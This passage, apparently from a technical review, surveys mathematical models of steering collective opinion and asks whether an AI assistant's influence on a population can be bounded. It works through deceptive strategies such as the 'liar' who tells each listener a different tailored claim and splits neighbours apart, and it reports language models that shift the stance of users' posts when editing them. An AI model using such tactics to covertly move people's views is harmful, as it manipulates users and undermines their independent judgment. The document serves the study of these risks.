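Suppose 100 people hold opinion 0.300 and 900 hold 0.451, with a radius of 0.15. The groups are 0.151 apart, so they ignore each other and would never move by themselves. The controller states 0.45 once. Each of the hundred averages the group's hundred opinions with the message and moves to 0.3015, which is exactly the shift the formula ε/(n + 1) allows for a group of 100. The nine hundred barely move. The groups are now slightly less than 0.15 apart, so at the next stage all thousand people average the same opinions and meet at 0.436. The hundred have moved by 0.136 in total, about ninety times the message's direct effect. If the target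 starts at 0.375, as in the benchmark, the single message has gained a hundred votes.

A controller can use the same sensitivity to cut people off from each other. Kurz studies an electorate shaped like a dumbbell, with a large group at each end of a long chain of single voters spaced one radius apart. Left alone, n voters in this arrangement settle in a number of stages that grows like n². If one speaker breaks the chain into short pieces, the number of stages grows no faster than n^(3/4).

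One speed limit holds for every population and every control, but it is a very weak safeguard. A person's next opinion is an average of opinions within ε of their present one, so nobody can move further than ε in a single stage. If ε is 0.15, a move of 0.3 takes at least two stages.

Proving stronger limits for divided populations requires showing that contacts stay fixed. In Kurz's proof about the two large groups, with k² voters in each large group and k voters in between, nobody enters or leaves anyone else's range during the first k/8 stages, whatever the speaker says. While contacts are fixed, the model is ordinary weighted averaging, and a large group moves by at most 1/k of a radius per stage. For the electorate described earlier, k is 80, so the proof covers only the first ten stages. Using the same method on a real population would require knowing that no sizeable groups are near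 the edge of each other's range.

### Controllers with a limited budget

In much of the later research, opinions change continuously, with each person drifting towards the people they listen to. This makes it easier to vary what the controller may do, and Estrada and colleagues compare several possibilities. The most powerful controller they describe adds a separate push to each person's opinion instead of stating opinions itself. It can bring any population to any target, for any continuous interaction function.

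If the controller pushes each person towards the target at a rate equal to their distance from it, the person furthest from the target keeps getting closer, because mutual influence never raises the highest opinion or lowers the lowest. This holds for any confidence radius, since the radius doesn't limit the controller's pushes. In a simulation in *Recent advances in opinion modeling* (2016), people with a radius of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 form three camps without the control and gather around the target with it.

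In *Sparse control of Hegselmann-Krause models*, Piccoli, Pouradier Duteil and Trélat (2018) require that the sizes of all the controller's pushes at any moment add up to no more than a cap M. They call such control sparse because the cap favours acting on few people at a time, and their strategies act on one. They also reverse the controller's goal, which is now to keep people from agreeing, for instance to stop investors from all making the same decision and crashing a market.

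Whether this is possible depends on the interaction function a(s), which describes how strongly two people respond to each other when their opinions are a distance s apart. The pull between them is s·a(s), and Piccoli and colleagues get different answers depending on how it behaves at very small and very large distances.

| | The pull fades to zero | The pull grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| As opinions get very close | The controller can always prevent full agreement | Black hole: from some starting opinions, no control can prevent full agreement |
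| As opinions get very far apart | Safety region: people who start far enough apart can stay apart | Basin of attraction: some people always come close, whatever the controller does |

The black hole limits how far views can be steered. For any budget, however large, people who all start close enough together will reach complete agreement in finite time. If the pull at short distances stays above some constant C but does not grow, a black hole still exists for budgets below C.

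But the black hole exists only if people attract each other more and more strongly as their differences vanish. In the ordinary bounded-confidence model, a(s) is 1 up to the confidence radius and 0 beyond it, so the pull within the radius is s, which shrinks to zero as people converge. The model therefore has no black hole, and any budget above zero is enough to prevent full agreement. It also has a safety region, since people outside each other's radius exert no pull on each other.

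In a large population, preventing agreement in this sense may make little practical difference. For the bounded-confidence function, the minimum separation that the proof guarantees between any two people is smaller than M/N, where M is the budget and N is the number of people. With a million people and a budget of 1, everyone could hold a different opinion, but the differences could be too small for any survey to detect.

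The same model gives a speed limit that holds however divided the population is, but it applies only to the average opinion. Piccoli and colleagues point out that this average stays constant without a controller, because any two people pull on each other equally and in opposite directions, so their influences cancel. Only the controller's pushes can change the average, by at most M/N per unit of time.

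This doesn't carry over to the version of the Hegselmann-Krause rule that updates in stages, because each person divides by the number of people in their own range, so the influences need not cancel. A limit on the average also doesn't protect an election. In the example of a thousand people, the single message won a hundred votes but moved the average opinion only from 0.4359 to 0.4360.

As with the influence weight, it matters whether the budget M grows with the population size N. A larger population is harder to move if M is fixed, but not if each additional person brings an additional conversation, because M then grows with N.

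### Controlling only who hears whom

A social media platform can influence opinions without stating any, by changing whose posts people see. Miller and Su (2026), in *Optimal Graphon Control of Collective Dynamics*, study a controller of this kind. A graphon is a continuous version of a table that lists how much attention each person gives to every other person. The controller may change the entries over time, but each person's attention must add up to 1, and no single source may receive more than a fixed maximum. The objective penalises disagreement along the way, attention concentrated on a few sources, and a final average opinion that differs from the target.

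A simple proof shows that this controller's reach is limited when the interaction is bounded-confidence. Once the population has split into groups that agree internally and are more than one radius apart, nobody responds to anyone in another group, so directing people's attention there changes nothing. No permitted control can then move anyone's opinion, and the groups can never be reconnected.

The controller has to act before the population finishes splitting, while people with intermediate opinions still link the two sides. In a numerical experiment, Miller and Su spread opinions over six confidence radii and put the target in the middle. When everyone gave equal attention to everyone else, the population froze into four equal groups by about time 1.9. When a trained neural network chose the attention weights, the whole population gathered at the target by about time 4.

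The experiment shows that a network controller can prevent a split, but it provides little evidence about moving a population to a new position, because the average opinion was at the target even without control. The trained weights also give only a lower limit on what such a controller could achieve.

With or without a confidence radius, such a controller also can't push opinions beyond their existing range if people only move towards opinions that others already hold. It therefore can't reach a target outside that range, or move a population that already agrees. Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024), in *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, give matching conditions for success: the network must stay sufficiently connected, the population must not break into separate groups, and the target must remain accessible. In their model, connections take time to strengthen or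 weaken, and Estrada and colleagues report that the control is sure to work only if it acts fast enough.

*Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) restricts the controller even more, allowing it only to add connections. The controller tries to push the median opinion past a threshold in a model where people stay partly attached to their original views. In the experiments, how far it gets depends on the shape of the network, where the favourable opinions are and how open people are to influence. The paper also proves that choosing the best connections is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. This is more of an obstacle to calculating an upper limit on the controller's influence than to the controller itself, which can do well with connections that are good but not the best.

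### Control through leaders

A controller may also be limited to steering a few leaders, whose opinions the others follow. *On the control of the Hegselmann-Krause model with leadership and time delay* (2021) proves that one leader can bring all followers to a chosen opinion if they start close enough to the leader and the leader's influence at that distance is strong enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more distant leader might still succeed. For example, a leader who is free to move could first approach the followers and then lead them away. *Opinion dynamics under common influencer assumption or leadership control* (2024) proves that a leader whose influence stays above zero at every distance can bring the followers to any opinion, however far away they start.

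Adding voters makes the eleven-voter bounded-confidence problem harder to calculate, but in a model with leaders, a very large population can make the calculation easier. *Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders* (Zimper, Djurdjevac and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the number of leaders is fixed and the number of followers grows without limit, the best control for the finite population approaches the best control for an infinite one. A controller can therefore solve the simpler infinite problem and use the result for a large finite group. The paper applies this to a Hegselmann-Krause model with random noise.

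The results here also depend on how each model sets the influence weight. In the version that Estrada and colleagues describe, a follower responds to the average pull of the other followers plus the average pull of the leaders, so a single leader can count for as much as all the followers together, even if there are a million of them. In the 2024 leader model, the leader's pull is divided by the number of followers. The leader can still steer them to any opinion, but needs longer when there are more of them.

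### The same radius with different means

The outcomes a controller can reach depend on what the controller can change as well as on the confidence radius. With a radius of 0.2, three messages from the speaker were enough to reunite the two groups of three at 0.334 and 0.666. At the same radius, a controller who could only change how much attention those six people pay to one another would never reunite them. If all six agreed at 0.5, the speaker could still lead them elsewhere, but the network controller couldn't move them. Replacing bounded confidence with DeGroot's rule mainly changes how long the speaker takes, since the speaker can still bring everyone as close as desired to a target.

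The limits therefore come more from what the controller is permitted to do than from bounded confidence, which makes the second premise, about what an assistant can do, more important. A recommendation system that only reorders other people's posts resembles the network controller, so that controller's reach limits might apply to it. An assistant, however, writes its own answers and can state an opinion that nobody in the population holds yet, so these proofs limit only how fast it could shift opinions. That speed limit is no more reliable than the estimate of w behind it, and it may not exist for a divided population.

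## One message for everyone, or a different one for each person

The campaign speaker sends everyone the same message, but an assistant could tell each user something different. A limit calculated for the campaign speaker covers the assistant only if sending different messages gives no advantage. It does give one in the eleven-voter benchmark, where a controller with separate messages beats one of the maximums proven for the campaign speaker.

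### Three meanings of "independent"

Someone who calls an assistant's users independent and individually reachable may mean that the users do not influence one another, that the messages they receive vary independently, or that the controller can choose each user's message separately. Any of these can be true without the others.

If users never influenced one another, steering a population of a million would be a million separate one-person control problems. The speed limit of wε per stage would then hold for everyone, because no push could set off a larger shift among the users. This assumption gives the firmest limit, even though it may seem to make people easier to steer. But it doesn't hold in the Hegselmann-Krause model, where people influence each other at every stage.

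Independent variation is a matter of chance. Suppose that everyone agrees, and that each person receives a message that misses their opinion by a random error with standard deviation s, small enough to stay in range. If the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the average opinion of n people shifts in one stage by a random amount with standard deviation

w·s·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With w = 0.1, s = 0.1 and a million people, the typical shift is 0.00001 if the errors are independent and 0.01 if everybody shares the same error. A correlation of only 0.01 between errors, too small to notice by comparing two conversations, gives a typical shift of 0.001, a hundred times the independent figure. How similar an assistant's answers are has to be measured, and is covered in a later section.

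Messages can also differ between people without anyone deciding who gets which. Kozitsin (2022), in *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models*, gives the controller a fixed number of accounts, such as bots, that influence others but aren't influenced by them. The population is very large, and everybody is equally likely to meet anybody. At each moment the controller chooses what share of the accounts voices each opinion, but not who meets which account. Kozitsin proves that an optimal mix always exists, though there may be more than one. The model represents people's responses as a table of probabilities that researchers could estimate from data. Kozitsin wanted the table to accommodate different update rules because a control worked out for one rule may fail if people follow another.

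*Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus* (Albi, Herty and Pareschi, 2014) adds the same push to everyone's opinion. *What is the optimal way to lie?* (Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram, 2025) lets one speaker claim a different opinion to each listener. *Optimizing Influence Campaigns* (Chen and Zaman, 2025) simulates an account that posts to a fixed set of followers. In these and the other models in the table, people influence one another.

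| Model | What the controller sets | Do people receive different things at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues | One stated opinion per stage | No |
| Albi and colleagues | One push, added to every opinion | No |
| Chen and Zaman, single account | One stated opinion for all followers | Followers all get the same; others get nothing directly |
| Kozitsin | The mix of opinions that the accounts voice | Yes, by chance |
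| Estrada and colleagues, direct control | A push for each person | Yes, by the controller's choice |
| Glendinning and colleagues | A stated opinion for each person | Yes, by the controller's choice |

### A push that everyone feels equally

A common push looks like the natural model of a broadcaster, and *Recent advances in opinion modeling* compares this kind of outside force to the effect of the media. In the model of Albi and colleagues, opinions change continuously, and

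rate of change of xᵢ = (pull of the other people on i) + u(t),

where u(t) is the same for everyone. The controller chooses u to keep opinions near a target, at a cost that grows with u².

Subtracting this equation for one person from the same equation for another cancels the push, so the distance between the two changes only through people's pulls on one another. Under bounded confidence, those pulls depend only on distances, so all the distances in the population develop as they would with no controller. The pulls cancel in pairs when summed over everyone, so the average moves at the rate u. The controller therefore shifts everyone's views along the scale by the same amount, without changing who converges and who splits.

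A common push therefore cannot merge groups that would have stayed apart. This is a true limit on its reach, and it is easy to calculate: a common push can place no more voters in a target interval than the largest number whose uncontrolled opinions fit into an interval of that width. In the eleven-voter benchmark, the groups that form without a controller have at most four voters each and are 0.30 apart. The target is 0.25 wide, so by the end of ten stages a common push can win at most four votes, while the campaign speaker can win all eleven.

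The result holds only if nobody reaches an end of the scale, where a push could squeeze groups together, and the whole population gets the same push. Albi and colleagues restrict the size of u to meet the first condition. Their model for very large populations doesn't meet the second, because people meet in pairs and each pair gets a push calculated from its own opinions. The push still cancels from the difference between the two people who meet. But pairs below the target are pushed up and pairs above it are pushed down, so this controller can bring distant groups together. Albi and colleagues also describe a variant in which the push acts more strongly on some opinions than on others, so it no longer cancels.

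At the other extreme, Estrada and colleagues consider a separate control for each person, which can bring everyone to any target. They doubt that a real controller could treat everybody individually and think it more reasonable to apply one control to everyone whose opinion lies in the same part of the scale.

That restriction barely limits the controller, because two different pushes are enough to bring any population to a target: up for people below it and down for people above it. The argument for individual pushes still applies, at any confidence radius. The controller only needs to know which side of the target each person is on, and an assistant might often learn that from what the person asks.

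### Two groups of five

Unlike with a push, people on both sides of a stated opinion move towards it. A common message can therefore bring groups together, although it may take longer than separate messages.

Suppose five people hold the opinion 0.2 and five hold 0.8, with a confidence radius ε of 0.15. The controller wants to bring the groups to 0.35 and 0.65. The furthest a message can move a group of n = 5 people in one stage is ε/(n + 1) = 0.15/6 = 0.025, which happens when the message is exactly 0.15 from the group's opinion and so still in range. Each group must move 0.15, so each needs six such steps.

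With separate messages, the controller first sends 0.35 to the lower group and 0.65 to the upper group, then keeps each message 0.15 ahead of that group's opinion. Both groups reach the target after six stages.

A common message can be within 0.15 of both groups only when the groups are at most 0.3 apart, which happens only at the finish. Until then, each message reaches at most one group and narrows the gap by at most 0.025. Shrinking the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 with common messages therefore takes at least twelve stages. The controller can do it in twelve by moving one group and then the other. It states 0.35, 0.375 and so on up to 0.475, then 0.65, 0.625 and so on down to 0.525.

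A controller who repeats 0.5 is 0.3 away from both groups and never reaches anyone.

| Controller | Groups after 6 stages | Groups after 12 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate messages | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| Common message that changes | 0.35 and 0.80 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| Constant message at 0.5 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

No other constant message works. A constant message of 0.35 draws the lower group toward that value, but the group never quite reaches it, and the message doesn't affect the upper group. Pushing everyone by the same amount also fails, because the gap between the groups stays at 0.6. A controller like Kozitsin's could have half its accounts address each group at the same time, but each person would then encounter accounts from the relevant half only about half of the time, so this gains little over addressing the groups in turn.

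The factor of two doesn't depend on w, the weight a message carries. Separate messages need 1/w stages and a common message needs 2/w, which is 10 and 20 stages if w is 0.1. The advantage of separate messages shrinks once the groups are close enough to hear the same message. Bringing all ten people to 0.5 under the original rule takes 10 stages with separate messages and 17 with a common one.

More groups make the difference larger, up to a point. With a radius of 0.15, the scale has room for at most four groups spaced far enough apart that no message reaches two of them. As long as they stay that far apart, addressing them one at a time takes at most four times as long as addressing them all at once.

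### Beating a proven maximum

In the eleven-voter benchmark, no common message can win more than four votes in two stages. Separate messages can win five.

In the first stage, the controller states an opinion of 0.44 to the voter at 0.3 and 0.06 to the voter at 0.2. It sends the mirror-image messages, 0.56 and 0.94, to the voters at 0.7 and 0.8, and nothing to anyone else. The voter at 0.3 moves up to 0.335 and the voter at 0.2 moves down to 0.165, so they are now too far apart to influence each other. In the second stage, the voter at 0.335 averages that opinion with the neighbour's 0.4 and a message of 0.48, and moves to 0.405, inside the target. The voter who started at 0.7 enters the target in the same way, and the three voters in the middle stay inside it. This puts five voters in the target, which is the maximum, because no choice of messages can move the voter who starts at 0.2 beyond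 0.34 in two stages.

All the distances in this example differ from the radius by at least 0.005, so rounding doesn't affect the result. The controller wins the extra vote by telling two neighbours opposite things, so that the one further out stops holding the other back. A controller that sends everyone the same message can't do that. The upper limits that Hegselmann and colleagues computed are correct for their controller, but they don't cover an assistant that can tell neighbours different things. Computing limits for such an assistant would require eleven messages per stage instead of one, and none of the studies in the first table does this.

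Separate messages can also make outcomes possible that a common message can never produce. Kurz noted that one speaker can't separate two voters who hold exactly the same opinion. Suppose everyone agrees, and the controller sends half the people a message ε above their opinion and the other half a message ε below. As long as they all hear each other, they share the same group average and differ only through the messages, so a gap of g between the halves becomes

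w(g + 2ε)

at the next stage. If the controller keeps this up, the gap approaches 2wε/(1 − w). That is more than ε only if w is more than 1/3. Above that weight the halves eventually stop hearing each other, and the controller can lead them apart. Below it, the group holds together whatever the controller tells its members, and its average moves by at most wε per stage.

If people did not influence one another, a speaker given any weight above zero could separate them by telling them different things. Mutual influence therefore helps protect a united population from such a speaker, although it can make a divided population easier to shift.

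### A liar with a different claim for each listener

Glendinning and colleagues offer the fullest treatment of separate messages. Their controller is one member of a population of N people, whom they call the liar. The liar has a true opinion, x_d, that never changes, and wants everybody else to adopt it. In conversation with person i the liar claims to hold the opinion yᵢ. Opinions change continuously, and

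rate of change of xᵢ = (1/N) × [P(xᵢ, yᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢ) + the sum of P(xᵢ, xⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the truthful people j].

The interaction function P gives the strength of person i's response. The liar's claim replaces the true opinion an honest member would have stated, and it counts as one opinion among N.

The liar chooses the claims to make this cost as small as possible:

C = ∫ [ (1/N) × the sum of ½(xᵢ − x_d)² + ν·Ψ ] dt, from time 0 to T.

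The sum measures how far people still are from the liar's opinion. Ψ is a penalty for some kind of lying, and ν sets how much the penalty matters. Glendinning and colleagues divide time into short steps of length Δt and find the best claims for one step at a time, which they acknowledge is usually not the best plan for the whole period. Their simulations therefore give lower limits on what an optimal liar could achieve.

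Without a penalty, the liar looks for a claim that would put the listener exactly at x_d by the next step. If there is none, the liar makes whichever claim moves the listener furthest toward x_d. The choice of claim depends on P. In a simulation with 50 members, truthful or lying, on a scale from −1 to 1, people listened to opinions at any distance, though less readily the more extreme their own views were. The liar claimed to hold the most extreme opinion on the far side of x_d from each listener, then switched suddenly to the truth when people were close. Under bounded confidence, an extreme claim would have no effect on most people, so the liar instead claims an opinion at the edge of each listener's confidence radius, on the side nearer to x_d, and shifts it as the listener moves. The liar can do this to everyone at once, while the campaign speaker does it to one group at a time.

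The main guarantee concerns a penalty for straying from the truth, proportional to the average of (yᵢ − x_d)². The liar now has to decide whether each listener is worth the lie, and lies only if the gain over the next step exceeds the cost. Let R be the confidence radius and D the distance between x_d and the person who starts furthest from it, with D greater than R. Glendinning and colleagues prove that everyone ends up at x_d if ν is below a threshold, which for small steps is approximately

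(Δt/N) × R·D / (D − R)².

The threshold is higher when people are more open-minded and lower when the most distant person is further away. Keeping the penalty ν below the threshold is sufficient for the liar to succeed, but not necessary. In one simulation with a radius of 0.2, the threshold was about 0.000448, and the liar still succeeded with ν equal to it. The most extreme person was out of reach at first, but less extreme neighbours drew that person in. With a larger penalty, some people may stay out of reach permanently.

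This threshold is not the amount of honesty that protects a population. It is proportional to Δt because the liar looks only one step ahead and weighs the penalty for a lie against the gain in that step. A liar who planned further ahead would accept a higher penalty now for later gains. The threshold also shrinks as N grows, but only because the liar counts as one voice among N.

### What consistency costs the liar

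Another penalty increases as the liar's claims to different people diverge. It is proportional to the average of (yᵢ − yⱼ)² over all pairs of listeners, where yᵢ is the claim made to listener i. It represents the difficulty of telling different people different things, which psychologists call the multiple-audience problem. As the penalty's weight ν grows, each claim approaches the average of all the claims, until everybody hears the same one.

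In a simulation with 50 members, the liar still made opposite extreme claims to different people when ν was 0.00001. When ν was 0.001, the liar made the same claim to everyone. That claim was −1 at first, because more people were above x_d than below it, and then jumped to the truth. This simulation again used people who listen at any distance. Even a liar who tells only the truth eventually moves such people to its own position, because they change position and the liar never does.

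Lying does make steering faster. Glendinning and colleagues derive a formula for the simplest case, in which the others already agree among themselves and respond with full strength at any distance. For N = 50 and steps of 0.1, an honest speaker takes about 35 units of time to halve the distance to x_d, while a liar facing a penalty of ν = 0.001 on untruths takes less than 12. The liar tells everybody the same lie in this case, because separate messages gain nothing when the population is united and there is a single target.

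The two-group example suggests that, under bounded confidence, forcing the liar to be consistent would mainly slow the liar down. Glendinning and colleagues leave that case to future work, asking how many liars would be needed to bring everyone to a chosen opinion if each could make only one claim at a time to the whole population. For the model that updates in stages, the lemma of Hegselmann and colleagues already shows that one liar is enough, given sufficient time and opinions that are not too close to the ends of the scale.

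Consistency over time can be a more serious obstacle. When the liar is penalised for sudden changes in its claims, the claims swing back and forth around x_d before they settle. A stricter version penalises the liar when its claims change differently from how an honest member's opinion would. If this penalty is large enough, the liar fails. Once the others agree among themselves, an honest member in the same position would join them, so a liar who has to look honest can no longer pull them away. This restriction on the speaker's behaviour is one of the few limits on reach for a speaker with separate messages. It would apply to an assistant only if users noticed and cared how its stated views changed.

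Glendinning and colleagues also model competing liars. If people listen to views at any distance from their own and the liars face equal penalties, the average opinion settles at a weighted average of the liars' goals. With goals of 0.5 and −0.5, and relative influence of 0.02 and 0.1, it settles at −1/3. Under bounded confidence, a liar who is reluctant to stray far from the truth can do better with a bolder rival than alone. The rival draws in people the reluctant liar couldn't have reached, and some of them come within range of both. A limit calculated for one assistant acting alone may therefore be too low when a second one is active.

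### Standing still or moving with the audience

Chen and Zaman compare a fixed message with a gradually changing one on a much larger scale. They took samples of 30,000 users from two Twitter networks, one from the 2016 US presidential election and one from the 2019 Gilets Jaunes protests in France. The follower links were real, but the opinion changes were simulated under bounded confidence with a radius of 0.1. A single account posted ten times a day for 365 simulated days to at most 100 followers.

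With a fixed message, the account stated an opinion of 1 all year to raise the average, 0 to spread opinions further apart, or 0.5 to bring them closer together. In most cases this had no effect, because the message was outside its followers' confidence radius. An account that adjusted its message by up to 0.001 a day did better at all three aims on both networks. In the election network, it moved the 95th percentile of opinion from 0.85 to 0.95 when it tried to raise the average.

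The two accounts also had different followers, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Chen and Zaman selected the fixed account's followers by assuming that a message can persuade people however far it is from their own opinion, and the other account's by assuming bounded confidence. The fixed messages were at the ends or the middle of the scale, so the simulations don't show how well a fixed message closer to the followers' opinions would have done.

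The size of the effect depends on assumed rates. A follower who hears only the account moves 3% of the remaining distance toward its message each day, or 0.003 at the edge of the radius. The message itself can move by only 0.001 a day, or 0.365 in a year, so over a long campaign this cap is what limits how far such a follower moves. Chen and Zaman introduced the cap because large jumps would make the account seem less human and might make it less persuasive.

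## Opinion models that include an AI assistant

The speaker in the control studies could be a politician, a newspaper or a network of bots. Since 2023, other researchers have added an AI system to the opinion model. Most of them assume how the system behaves rather than look for its best strategy, so the shifts they report are lower limits on what a deliberate controller could achieve. Some of these models also give people a lasting attachment to their original opinions, which matters more for an upper bound on steering than anything the models assume about AI.

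### A language model with one fixed opinion

*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) adds a large language model to the Hegselmann-Krause model. The simulated population has three groups. Non-users hear only other people. Partial users also hear the language model, but only when its opinion is within their confidence radius. Full reliers hold whatever opinion the language model gives.

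The AI system's opinion never changes during a run, because the researchers assume that one person's questions have almost no effect on a system trained on huge amounts of past text. Opinions lie between −1 and 1, and people with more contacts have more influence. Each person also gives a random weight to their own current opinion, which slows changes in their opinion but doesn't keep it near where it started.

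Li and colleagues simulated 100 people for 100 rounds under 7,986 combinations of the confidence radius, the language model's opinion and the sizes of the three groups, and ran each combination 100 times. Of these settings, only the language model's opinion correlated with the average shift in opinion. The number of users also matters, because tripling the share of partial users clearly changed the outcome when the researchers changed one setting at a time. The correlation misses this effect because the language model's opinion was positive as often as negative, so extra users increased the upward shift in half the runs and the downward shift in the other half, and the two cancelled out.

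Their best-known result is that final opinions were 38.6% more spread out when everyone was a partial user of the language model than when nobody used it (a standard deviation of 0.370 against 0.267). When everyone relied on it fully, the spread was zero.

This study does not optimise anything over time. The settings the researchers call "optimal" are the combinations that scored highest in the sweep. A language model with one fixed opinion corresponds to a controller who repeats the same message at every stage. A constant message can fail completely where a changing one succeeds, as happened with the two groups of five.

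### An AI that repeats what people already think

A language model learns from what people write, so its opinion might depend on theirs. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated 500 people who consult an "Oracle" whose opinion is always the average of everyone's. If people listened to the Oracle however far its opinion was from their own, they all converged near 0.5, even when its weight was only 0.01. Separate groups usually survived if people listened only when the Oracle's opinion was within their confidence radius.

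A weight of 0.01 is enough because the Oracle pulls all groups towards the same point, so the gap between any two of them shrinks by 1% per stage. With a radius of 0.16, two groups that start 0.33 apart are close enough to influence each other after 73 stages. A model's predictions therefore depend heavily on whether people apply their confidence radius to an AI as they do to other people. Rodrigo's simulations can be run either way, and Li and colleagues assume that some people do and others don't.

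Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add a similar system to DeGroot's model. Their AI averages people's beliefs using fixed training weights, which may favour some groups, and moves gradually from its previous output towards the new average. They ask whether this AI brings people closer to the truth. If it updates too quickly, no range of training weights helps reliably across different social networks, because the AI is learning from beliefs it has just shaped.

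Like the controller who could only change who hears whom, this AI can't move anyone's belief outside the original range, because its output is always an average of beliefs that people hold or held earlier. It can still change whose opinion prevails, even without an opinion of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a majority whose members mostly listen to one another already has extra influence, and that training weights tilted towards the majority add to it.

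### How language models change what people write

Real language models don't simply return the average of what people think. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from five families: Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen. They asked the models to turn a one-sentence argument into a social media post or to improve an existing post, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a similar feature for improving posts, which it has since dropped.

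Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias is the score after editing minus the score before. The software put 87% of the human-written posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, improved posts on six topics, moving them towards "in favour" on five and towards "against" on atheism. Models from the other families mostly shifted texts in the same directions, which may reflect overlapping training data.

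Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude edits that reversed the writer's position from their main analysis, since few people would publish them. They report separately how often these reversals happened.

| Topic of the post | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
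| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

In one case, a different model turned a sarcastic post with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax into an earnest warning about melting ice.

Some reversals are probably scoring errors, but errors alone would be unlikely to produce 60.8% in one direction and 0.4% in the other. A rewrite might also score as more extreme just because it is clearer, but that would push the two sides apart instead of moving both the same way. As a further check, the researchers told Gemma to favour conservative or liberal views, and the bias moved as expected. They list the lack of human readers to judge the edits as a limitation.

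A model's stated opinion only partly predicts how it will edit posts. The correlation between stated opinions and edits was 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a positive opinion but edited posts in the other direction.

The people who deploy a model can also change its lean. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the language model Grok to add context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Another language model sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the share of supportive claims was 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to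 38.

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The one asking for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary accounted for 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from zero. The posts date from 2016 and concern a single topic, and nobody measured the effect on readers. Still, Gemma had leaned the other way on the same topic, so the direction of the bias isn't a fixed property of language models, and a single line of instructions can largely determine it.

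### People who keep part of their original opinion

To estimate what such a lean would do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It is DeGroot's weighted averaging with one addition: at every stage, each person returns part of the way to the opinion they started with. If λ is a person's stubbornness,

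xᵢ(t+1) = λ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) × (the weighted average of the opinions that person i hears at stage t).

With λ = 0 this is DeGroot's rule, and with λ = 1 nobody ever moves. (Many texts, including those by Shirzadi and colleagues and Proskurnikov and Tempo, use λ for the opposite quantity, openness to influence.)

The three people in a row who started at 0, 0.6 and 0.9 all converged on 0.514 under DeGroot's rule. If each has a stubbornness of 0.5, they instead settle at about 0.185, 0.554 and 0.785. The Friedkin-Johnsen model therefore explains lasting disagreement without a confidence radius.

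It also has better experimental support than most of its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a 2017 paper by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that describes it as the only such model tested on people in a sustained series of experiments. Its weakness is that every opinion a person hears pulls their own toward it, and more distant opinions pull harder. *Towards Consensus* (2022) points out that real people may ignore a very different view, or hold their own more firmly after hearing it.

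### The AI as an invisible neighbor

In the version that Tsirtsis and colleagues propose, the AI doesn't talk to anyone directly. It rewrites what people say to one another. If person j holds the opinion xⱼ, others perceive

m·xⱼ + (1 − m)·ν,

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and 1 − m is the strength of its pull towards ν. Substituting this into the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gives

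xᵢ(t+1) = λ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) × [m × (the weighted average of the opinions that i hears) + (1 − m)·ν].

The last term has the same effect as giving everyone one more contact who always holds the opinion ν, which is why the researchers call the AI an "invisible neighbor." An assistant that stated ν to each person directly would give the same equation, so the result isn't limited to edited posts.

The long-run effect on the average opinion is easy to derive if everyone has the same λ and influence is balanced, meaning that the weights people give to any one person add up to 1. Averaging the equation over the whole population then removes the network. Let x̄ be the original average and X the long-run average. Once the average has stopped changing,

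X = λ·x̄ + (1 − λ)·[m·X + (1 − m)·ν].

Solving for X and subtracting x̄ gives the long-run shift:

X − x̄ = (1 − λ)(1 − m)(ν − x̄) / (1 − (1 − λ)m).

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare this with the one-off bias, (1 − m)(ν − x̄), which is how far a single round of editing moves the average expressed opinion. If the AI's pull is weak (m = 0.95) and ν is 0.4 above the original average, the one-off bias is 0.02.

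| Stubbornness λ | Long-run shift of the average | Multiple of the one-off bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.333 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.124 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.042 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

With stubbornness λ = 0.1, a bias of 0.02 per edit grows to a long-run shift of 0.124, because people pass on opinions the AI has already moved and the AI then moves those opinions again. With λ = 0.5, the long-run shift is slightly smaller than the one-off bias. The bias is amplified whenever m(1 − λ) > λ, which for m = 0.95 means λ below about 0.49.

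The formula becomes simpler in terms of the AI's influence weight, w. Here w = (1 − λ)(1 − m), and the long-run shift is

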